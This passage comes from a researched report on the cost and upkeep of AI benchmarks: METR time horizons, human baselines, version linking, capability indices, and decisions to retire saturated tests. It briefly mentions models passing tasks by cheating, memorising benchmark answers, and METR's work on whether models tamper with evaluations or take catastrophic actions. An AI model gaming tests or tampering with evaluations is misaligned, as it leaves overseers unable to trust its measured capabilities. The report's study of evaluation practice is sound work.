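METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but in its progress report for December to February it already described the new version as nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Software can still calculate a horizon above that level, but the result depends more on the assumed shape of the curve and less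 on tasks the model has attempted.

Some evidence suggests that METR's assumed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is wrong in places. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

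So adding more 10-minute tasks does little to spread out the difficulty of a suite. There may also be another flat stretch above 16 hours, where there was too little data to see one. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's finding that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also found that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

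Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If human baselines had to keep up with that growth and hourly pay stayed constant, their cost per task would also rise tenfold each year.

The time needed to build the tasks makes this worse. Suppose the best model's horizon is 40 hours when work on a new suite begins, and the suite takes six months to finish. At that rate, the horizon will be about 127 hours at release and 400 hours six months later. For the suite to last those six months after release, it has to include tasks ten times as long as the horizon when work began. Three successful baselines for one 400-hour task would cost $120,000, and each would take someone ten weeks of full-time work.

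According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the times for the new long tasks are estimates. This is probably because measuring them would be expensive.

In the trial where models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that needs judgement. But METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's account is harsher and says that no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. A design can apparently come close to METR's bar, or just pass it, without METR's staff wanting to use it.

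Judgement tasks shift much of the cost from human baselines to grading. If ten models each produce six evaluation designs and a researcher needs an hour to score each one, grading takes 60 hours, or $6,000 at $100 an hour. Unlike a baseline, grading has to be paid for again with every new model. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### What estimated times do to the uncertainty

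METR set the length of most tasks in the earlier suite to the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. If three people finish a task in 4, 8 and 16 hours, for example, it counts as an 8-hour task. For tasks without reliable baselines, METR used experts' estimates or times from quality checks. Cotra notes that these substitutes were more common for the long tasks, which matter most for evaluating the strongest models.

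An error in one task's time estimate does little harm if the errors on other tasks are unrelated. Suppose experts' guesses for 20 long tasks are each typically off by a factor of two, some too high and some too low. The average will be off by only about 17%. But if the experts underestimate every task by half, the average will be too low by half, however many tasks there are.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found the same pattern in METR's data. METR's calculation treats human times as known exactly. Allowing for their uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%, but a shared error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

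When ErnestScribbler also took account of failed human attempts, the horizons rose by 28–47%. People who fail would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, so averaging only the successes makes a task look shorter than it is. This bias runs opposite to the one METR describes, in which contractors unfamiliar with the work make tasks look longer than they would be for an expert on the job. Whether the two biases cancel out depends on which people the horizon is meant to represent.

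The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Suppose the best horizon rises from 10 to 40 hours in eight months, doubling every four months. If every human time is double its true value, the true horizons are 5 and 20 hours, and the doubling time is still four months.

However, an error that affects only the long tasks would change the trend. If only the times above 16 hours were double their true values, the true rise would be from 10 to about 20 hours, and one doubling would have taken all eight months. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one.

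A maintainer who can't afford baselines for every long task can still use a few to correct the estimates. With the success rate above, one successful baseline on each of five 40-hour tasks would cost about $39,000, while three on each of 20 tasks would cost $468,000. If measured times averaged 1.5 times the estimates, the maintainer could raise all the other estimates by half. If the ratio of measured to estimated time varied by a factor of two from task to task, the correction would have a standard error of about 36%, which is large but much smaller than a factor of 2.3.

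The five tasks should be a random sample, because choosing the ones people are most likely to finish would hide the problem the baselines are meant to reveal. The length of failed attempts is also worth recording, since someone who gives up after 30 hours would have needed more than 30 to finish.

### The argument that replacement keeps getting more expensive

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the cost of keeping a benchmark useful rises faster than the models' capability. In their model, the ability of a task to separate the best AI systems is:

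φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when a task's difficulty matches the capability of the best systems, and falls when the task is too easy or too hard. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaked answers and training aimed at the benchmark. A task with an exposure of 0.5 is half as useful as an unexposed task of the same difficulty. The validity of the whole benchmark is the sum of its tasks' usefulness, weighted by their importance.

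As models improve, easy tasks stop contributing to a benchmark's validity. To restore it, the maintainer has to buy new tasks whose difficulty matches the new frontier. Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than prove, that harder tasks cost more and that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last. Because of this assumption, the replacement cost in their model also rises more and more steeply.

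Whether cost rises "faster than capability" also depends on how one measures capability. At $100 an hour, three baselines cost $300 for each hour of a task's length. Cost therefore rises in proportion to capability if capability means the time horizon in hours, but it doubles with each step if capability means the number of times that horizon has doubled. Budgets depend on cost per year, which rises very quickly at recent rates of progress under either measure.

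A shortage of suitable experts explains the assumed curve. Writing a hard item takes knowledge of the field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill at designing tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that few people have all of these, and that 10,000 ordinary evaluators can't replace 100 exceptional ones.

Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. More than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average about 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. In the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, the premium was 35–50%, while people doing routine tasks earned almost none. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter.

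The 50% premium supports the claim that harder work costs more per hour, but it is small next to the effect of task length. Going from 8 hours to 40 raises the price of three baselines from $2,400 to $12,000, and the premium would then raise it to $18,000. The premium also comes from comparing easier and harder tasks, not earlier and later years, so it doesn't show that pay rises as models improve. Costs could still rise steeply if each usable item takes more hours and discarded drafts, which an hourly premium doesn't measure.

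Esposito and Zhang also argue that private developers will invest too little in public benchmarks, even if the cost curve isn't steep. A good public benchmark helps companies, researchers and regulators who contributed nothing to it. A developer that receives only a fifth of the benefit will stop spending once another dollar returns it only a dollar, even though that dollar would still produce five dollars of benefit overall. They therefore call for sustained public or quasi-public funding.

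### Cheaper ways to add difficulty

AI can do part of the work of writing tasks. The SWE-rebench project showed that software can already turn past code changes into thousands of tasks, and models can look for contradictions in a task for less than a dollar. METR's trial suggests that people still have to decide what is worth measuring, but given the improvement within a year, that may not be true for long.

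A model usually can't write the reference solution to a task that is too hard for it. One way around this is to have the model put a subtle fault into a working program and ask other models to find it, with the original program as the reference solution. But the reference solution makes up only 15% of the 40-hour total in the first table, and the rest is human baselines. AI help with writing therefore saves little time if the benchmark still needs three people to complete every task.

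Esposito and Zhang also assume in their model that a task's difficulty comes from the quality of its writer. This is often untrue when software can check the answers. One 8-hour task in METR's suite is to make a program for testing financial trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. A grader can time the program and compare its output with the original's. Changing the target to 60 times faster would make the task harder with almost no extra writing.

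It might also make the task impossible. Kwa and colleagues had at least one person complete each task, which confirmed that it was possible and helped measure its length. A maintainer who drops baselines needs another way to prove that a task is possible, and one successful attempt is enough. On a 40-hour task, paying for one success instead of three would save about $15,600, including the cost of failed attempts.

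Large, well-specified software projects can also serve as harder tasks. Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run), or adapted a huge game to another system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. An evaluator can test a new compiler on existing programs and compare the results with those from an established compiler, so a very hard task doesn't need an exceptional expert to write every part of it. Still, Cotra expected METR to struggle to create new software tasks of the kind already in its suite that were hard enough to measure the agents of late 2026.

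Tasks that software can check may also overstate AI ability and progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately trained models in these areas, where software can check answers, and progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

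The argument in *The Benchmark Ceiling* is therefore stronger for work such as unusual medical diagnoses or legal cases without precedent, where experts have to agree on the answer before anyone can grade it. For much of software engineering, a maintainer can find difficult tasks more cheaply, but those tasks may stop being useful sooner because developers can train on the same kind of problem.

Some comparisons don't need human baselines. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, using item response theory to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the models' results. A new benchmark can be added if enough models already on the scale have been tested on it. Not having to time people would save $23,400 of the $27,400 cost of a 40-hour task like the one in the first table.

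The scale still needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, so maintainers still have to pay for writing them. It also can't show whether a model can do a week of someone's work. For that, a maintainer can time people on a small sample of tasks from different parts of the scale and use those times to convert scores into hours. The conversion is only reliable up to the longest task that people have completed, so the sample has to include some of the long, expensive tasks.

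## Changing versions while keeping scores comparable

Repairing, deleting or adding tasks can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. The maintainers of WorkBench, a benchmark for workplace agents, corrected it two years after release. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, although the fixes could affect the result on only about 14% of the tasks. Someone who compared a new model's 60% on the corrected version with GPT-4's old 49% would see an 11-point gain, but eight of those points would come from the repairs.

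Rerunning every old model on the new version would keep scores comparable, but it costs money. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and each model makes five attempts per task at $2 per attempt, rerunning 30 models costs $30,000. Some models can't be rerun because their providers have withdrawn them. Maintainers therefore usually rerun a few models and use those results to estimate how the rest would have scored.

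### Publishing a new version

The first step is to number the new version and keep the old one unchanged. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark where agents operate a computer, defines each release with a manifest, a short file listing the exact versions of the tasks, websites, code and operating-system images. If a release needs a correction, the maintainers create a new manifest instead of editing the old one. They treat scores as comparable only within one release, and every run's record includes the release used.

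The maintainer should then publish a list of the changes, task by task. The type of change determines how much of the old data is still usable:

| Change | What to do with old results |
|---|---|
| Corrected answer key or test | Rescore the saved answers |
| Deleted task | Recalculate the old scores without it |
| New instruction, files or limits | Rerun that task |
| Added task | Run the old models on it |
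| New harness | Rerun everything |

The maintainer next does an overlap run, in which some of the same models attempt both versions. Running five models on the new version of the 100-task benchmark would cost $5,000. If only 30 tasks have changed and the maintainer has saved the old results, running just those 30 would cost $1,500.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) recommends that these shared models, or anchors, cover the range of old scores and come from several developers. Some should have open weights, and the maintainer should run the others before their providers withdraw them.

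Finally, the maintainer estimates how much scores shifted between versions and states which comparisons are still valid. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, suggest that versions can form one linked series, published with the overlap results, if the models' scores shift by about the same amount and their ranking is stable. Otherwise, they suggest comparing models only within a version.

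### How a link works and how it fails

Suppose four models have taken both versions of a benchmark. The table shows three possible sets of results on version 2, each with an average gain of 5.5 points.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2, similar gains | Version 2, strong models gain more | Version 2, no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% | 38% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
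| C | 60% | 66% | 68% | 74% |
| D | 70% | 75% | 84% | 68% |

A fifth model, E, scored 68% on version 1 before its provider withdrew it. A new model, F, has scored 77% on version 2. If E had gained about as much between versions as the other four models, it would probably have scored about 73.5% on version 2, which is 3.5 points below F.

If strong models gain more than weak ones, adding the average gain gives the wrong answer. A straight line fitted to the four results is version 2 = 1.54 × version 1 − 24.2, which predicts that E would score 80.5% on version 2, 3.5 points higher than F.

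If the score changes follow no clear pattern, neither method works. Models A and C gained 12 and 14 points, while B and D each lost 2. The old tests may have rejected the coding style of the developer of A and C. E's score could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 82%, so the maintainer should start a new series.

A high correlation between versions isn't enough to justify adding the average. In this example, the correlation is above 0.99 even when strong models gain more. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a regularly updated benchmark for models that handle images and text, uses correlations to check that its versions are consistent. Such correlations can show that the order of the models has barely changed, but not that a score of 60% still means the same thing.

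Revising a benchmark or deleting some of its tasks can affect one model's score much more than others'. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to all 19 agents. When METR recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of its high scores on just a few research tasks.

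### METR's January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* is the best-documented example of a version change. In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks it uses to measure time horizons and the software that runs those tasks.

METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 of the original tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long they take people, and 13 both. The remaining 102 original tasks are unchanged and make up 45% of the new suite. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to pass by cheating.

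The number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But people had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to the Inspect framework. It made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer available. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the harness, and other models had been too far behind the best models when they were released to affect the trend.

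At six attempts per task, 14 models would make about 19,000 attempts. That would cost $38,000 at $2 each, compared with $90,000 for all 33 models. METR hasn't published the actual cost, and long tasks probably cost more.

METR's comparison gives both estimates for seven models:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
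| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. A maintainer who checked only the geometric average of the changes in horizon, a fall of about 4%, might conclude that almost nothing had happened.

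Costa tested whether the revision had changed all seven horizons by the same percentage. If it had, a line fitted to the logarithms of the old and new horizons would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The January figures in the table give a slope of about 1.26, which by itself would shorten a doubling time from 165 days to 131.

Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would require about 31 similar models. Choosing anchors with a wider range of scores would reduce that number.

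METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall. Even so, the 34-day difference shows how much a trend can depend on which tasks happen to be ready. METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, so the 3.6-month doubling time in that update isn't directly comparable with the 131 days either.

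The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trends. These are the earliest points, so they strongly influence the slope.

### Separating the tasks from the software

To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. Each figure below is a time horizon in minutes.

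| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not run | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not run | 320 |

(The last column differs slightly from METR's main estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.)

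Switching software lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 7%, and switching tasks then raised it by 19%. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% when METR used Vivaria but by 53% when it used Inspect, so the split between software and task effects is less clear for o3.

On the old tasks, the software had no consistent effect, with differences ranging from −35% for GPT-4o to +34% for Sonnet 4.5. Some of this variation is chance. But when METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its harness suited them. On the new tasks, the software made little difference to any of the three models.

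METR concludes that most of the changes came from the tasks and random variation. One GPT-4 result supports this. METR had run an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was withdrawn. This appears to be the March 2023 version in the earlier table, so the software can't explain the 35% fall in its horizon. There is no such comparison for GPT-5, whose horizon rose the most.

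Running five models on the 170 old tasks with the new software takes about 5,100 attempts, or roughly $10,000 at $2 per attempt. A maintainer can avoid much of the ambiguity by changing the software and the tasks in separate releases, with an overlap run for each.

### Alternatives to rerunning old models

Maintainers can also connect old and new results without an overlap run. The alternatives differ in cost, and each depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

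| Method | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot | Storage, and running new models on the old version too | The old version still works, and its faults are tolerable |
| Rescoring saved outputs | Storage and grading | The change wouldn't have affected what the model did |
| Chain-linking | Running at least one model on both versions at every change | Other models would have shifted by the same proportion |
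| Joint statistical scale | Little computing, but many results from overlapping sets of models | A single number describes a model's ability |

A frozen snapshot is the simplest option. For example, METR still publishes its old estimates beside the new ones. But comparing a new model with a withdrawn one requires running the new model on the old tasks, with their faults. In the 100-task example, this adds $1,000 per model. That expense could be worth paying for the first few models after a revision, because they also serve as extra anchors.

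When only the grading has changed, rescoring saved attempts is much cheaper than running the models again. Text answers take up almost no space, but for agents the maintainer may need to save all the files they produced. At 10 cents per gigabyte, storing 500 attempts of 1 GB each costs about $50 a month. Rescoring doesn't work when the instruction has changed, because old attempts don't show what the agent would have done with the new one. In Terminal-Bench's query-optimize task, for example, Buchanan and colleagues added the missing rule that the database file must stay identical.

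METR could use saved attempts to revise the horizons of all 33 original models. Of the 170 old tasks, 115 kept their definition, including 13 for which only the human time changed. Estimates from those tasks would be noisier, but they would put every model on the same basis without new runs.

METR also used saved results to fix a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. A penalty in the curve-fitting formula had made the curves too shallow, which overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak models. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. METR recorded the correction in its public log but kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so quoted figures with that label need a date to show which calculation produced them.

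Rescoring can also favour the newest model. In DeepFact, the benchmark of claims from research reports, a model that disagrees with an answer can submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the answer before the model is scored. A model challenges only the answers it disagrees with, so errors it shares with the answer key remain. Huang and colleagues keep a snapshot and a list of changes for each version, but rescoring older models on the revised answers removes only part of the newest model's advantage.

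### Chain-linking, as in price indices

Statistics offices have a similar problem with price indices, because the goods people buy change over time. They price the old and new baskets in the same period, then multiply the growth measured with each. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours on an old suite. On the new suite, the 4-hour model has a horizon of 5 hours, and a later model has a horizon of 20. The horizon has grown fourfold on each suite, or 16-fold overall, so the later model's horizon would be 16 hours on the old scale.

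Linking old and new scores through a shared model requires only one such model per revision, but the result can depend heavily on which model is used. With METR's January figures, linking through GPT-5 would convert an old time horizon of 60 minutes to 93 minutes, while linking through the March 2023 GPT-4 would convert it to 39 minutes.

Errors also build up with each revision. If every link has an independent error of about 15%, the total after four links is about 30%. If all four are 15% too high, the total error is 75%. METR's trend since 2019 isn't chain-linked, because it combines old and new estimates without rescaling either.

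### Joint scales

A joint scale uses many models and benchmarks at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so Epoch AI expects a model with a capability of 150 to score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

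A maintainer can treat two versions of a benchmark as separate benchmarks on this scale. Each version then has its own slope, so the scale can account for a revision that helps strong models more, but not for one that mainly helps a single developer's models, because each model has only one capability value.

Ho and colleagues found such differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

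The calculation itself costs almost nothing, but producing the scores is expensive. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks in a few seconds. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to connect the benchmarks. Until some models do well on a new benchmark, its estimated difficulty is uncertain and probably too high.

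The current index uses 41 benchmarks. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a very strong model with dozens of results could still fail to qualify if nearly all are above 90%. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New data can change every other model's index score, so these scores need a date too.

The index seems reliable for broad comparisons and long-term trends. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. However, two indices can correlate this strongly and still rank similar models differently.

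Two indices that use the same method aren't automatically comparable. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation, Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch AI's index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

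## Deciding which evaluations to sustain, reduce or retire

An evaluator with a fixed budget can't keep every benchmark running, repaired and hard enough for the newest models. Adding up a benchmark's costs over a year shows how expensive it is to keep and which savings are worth the effort.

### A yearly budget for an invented evaluator

Suppose a nonprofit maintains one agent benchmark and tests 12 models on it each year. Every input in this table is an assumption.

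| Cost | Assumptions | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 tasks, 4 attempts at each, $8 per attempt, 15% repeated, 12 models | 100 × 4 × $8 × 1.15 × 12 | $44,160 |
| Staff | 2 staff weeks per model, $4,000 a week | 12 × 2 × $4,000 | $96,000 |
| Repairs | 30 repairs, $600 each (6 hours at $100 an hour) | 30 × $600 | $18,000 |
| New tasks | 20 tasks, 64 hours each, $100 an hour | 20 × 64 × $100 | $128,000 |
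| Total | | | $286,160 |

The $8 is meant to cover tokens, computing and grading, and is plausible for a strong model in 2026. On CursorBench, a coding test, Claude Opus 5 cost $8.23 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $17.32, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Thirty repairs would be a lot for one year, though Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed 28 for its 89 tasks. The 64 hours for a new task consist of 40 to write, build and check it, and 24 for three people to complete it at 8 hours each.

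The staff figure is the least certain, because METR hasn't published how many working hours its one to two weeks per model involve. The budget also leaves out managers, offices and failed human attempts. If people failed as often as they did in METR's original suite, the failed attempts would add about $46,000.

The next table changes two of the assumptions. In one case an attempt costs $80 instead of $8. In another, each human baseline takes 40 hours instead of 8, which raises the work on a new task from 64 hours to 160.

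| | Starting case | $80 attempts | 40-hour baselines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | $44,160 | $441,600 | $44,160 | $441,600 |
| Staff | $96,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Repairs | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| New tasks | $128,000 | $128,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Total | $286,160 | $683,600 | $478,160 | $875,600 |
| Largest cost | New tasks (45%) | Runs (65%) | New tasks (67%) | Runs (50%) |

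At $80 per attempt, testing one model costs $36,800 before staff time. Actual costs are getting close to that. A run of ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents in games they have never played, cost $20,700 with Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures in the 40-hour column are probably too low. They assume the writing time is still 40 hours, although the reference solution alone could take that long, and they leave out failed human attempts, which would add about $228,000. Longer tasks also use more tokens. If token use follows the relationship AISI found and tokens account for the full price of an attempt, having 20 such tasks among 100 would raise the cost of the runs from $44,160 to between $62,000 and $80,000.

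These differences determine which cuts save the most. Halving the number of attempts saves 32% of the budget when each attempt costs $80, but less than 8% when each costs $8. In the starting case, the evaluator would save three times as much by testing six models instead of 12 as by halving attempts, because each model costs $8,000 in staff time and $3,680 to run. Repairs and new tasks cost $146,000 however many models the evaluator tests.

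### What a score has to be worth

Deciding whether to keep an evaluation starts with identifying the decision its score informs. Suppose a company would lose $200,000 by choosing the wrong model for its customer-service agents, and a good evaluation cuts the chance of that mistake from 30% to 10%. The evaluation is worth $40,000 to the company. That would pay for testing three more models, but not for the whole benchmark, which costs $286,160. Eight such companies together could justify the full cost.

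Some errors cost far more. If releasing a model without adequate safeguards would cause $20 million in harm, an evaluation that lowers the chance of such a release by two percentage points is worth $400,000. It may be worth keeping even if it informs only one decision a year. These numbers are guesses, but an evaluator who can't name any decision that would change with the score has a good reason to stop paying for the evaluation.

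The scores also have to distinguish between the models being considered. A benchmark that every leading model passes can't help anyone choose among them, but it may still show whether a small, cheap model has caught up. An evaluator who keeps it for that purpose can test only small models and stop writing new tasks. A saturated test of dangerous abilities is also somewhat useful for screening, since a model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to manage hard ones.

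Finally, someone else may already run the same evaluation. If their results are public, recent and detailed enough, a small check costs much less than a second full run. The table shows the costs of four options for the hypothetical evaluator in the starting case.

| Option | When it makes sense | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sustain | An expensive decision depends on the score, the models still differ, and nobody else tests them | $286,160 a year |
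| Reduce | The score matters only for smaller models or as an occasional check | $25,680 a year for 4 models, 50 tasks, 2 attempts, 1 staff week per model and 10 repairs |
| Reuse | Another group publishes comparable results | $12,912 a year to check 12 models on 30 tasks, with 1 attempt and 1 staff day each |
| Retire | No decision depends on the score, or a better test exists | About $26,400 once, then storage |

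Reusing another group's work depends on that group continuing it. An evaluator that relies on someone else's leaderboard should check when a model was last added to the leaderboard.

### How evaluators have chosen

METR does not measure some important models. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without time horizons. METR says its capacity is limited and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It tends to prioritize estimates that feed into assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, though it measures some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. This matters because readers might otherwise suspect that a missing model had an awkward result.

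Skipping a release often loses little information. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that its measurements are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and more for models like Claude Opus 4.5. METR argued that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the best one or 10% or 20% above it. If a new model is probably 10% better, two staff weeks of testing would therefore be too imprecise to confirm the improvement. Skipping is riskier when a model might be a large improvement or comes from a developer whose models METR has rarely tested.

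Producing another time-horizon estimate also takes METR's staff away from other work. METR's progress report for December to February describes early work on whether models would take catastrophic actions and whether they can tamper with evaluations.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) made a bigger cut. According to a notice on its website, the team has paused adding new models so it can concentrate on measuring reliability. Hugging Face reported the pause in April 2026, and the notice was still up in November. The top performers on the site's front page were all models from 2025, so someone choosing among current models would learn little from them.

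The pause still seems reasonable. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times to measure consistency would raise the cost of the original nine-model study from $40,000 to about $320,000. The same money could pay for testing 72 models once each. But Hugging Face also cites research by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues that found recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If so, testing dozens more models once each would not show how consistently an agent performs, which a company needs to know before it lets the agent work alone.

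The team has also declared its CORE-Bench benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5, running in the Claude Code harness, scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grades. A maintainer who looked only at the automatic score might have kept paying to run a benchmark that could measure little further progress.

AI companies describe these choices in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The 2026 cards contain more examples of companies reducing or rebuilding saturated tests than simply deleting them. One example is Anthropic's treatment of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% in February. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of that model's system card, Anthropic considered all current cybersecurity benchmarks saturated and wrote that it could no longer use them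 to track progress. This is a little hard to reconcile with the model's 66% on another benchmark, CyberGym, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

In April, Anthropic (2026) reported a large jump in many benchmark scores for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still ran Cybench, but made 10 attempts at each challenge instead of 30. It used only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity results. The model solved all 35. It would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five, so the smaller run was enough to confirm that Cybench had become too easy.

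In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his review of the card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, that Anthropic had used this as a reason to skip much of the manual testing. Mowshowitz understood the choice but disliked it, because regular testing keeps a team in practice.

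Being weaker than Mythos Preview doesn't show that a model is safe for everyone to use, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. A model that is weaker overall could also be better at one dangerous task. Skipping tests makes most sense when the stronger model has passed them with the same safeguards and the same group of users.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, but only 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the benchmark was rebuilt because the old version no longer distinguished between models. The 61-point drop could reflect harder material, memorised answers to the older vulnerabilities, or both. A three-month window commits the maintainer to finding new vulnerabilities for as long as the test is in use.

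OpenAI (2026) also updated some of its alignment evaluations after Astra's release. On 22 September it added a note to the main text of the system card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can so compare Astra's results on both versions, which wouldn't have been possible if OpenAI had waited until its next model to update the evaluations.

### Retiring a benchmark openly

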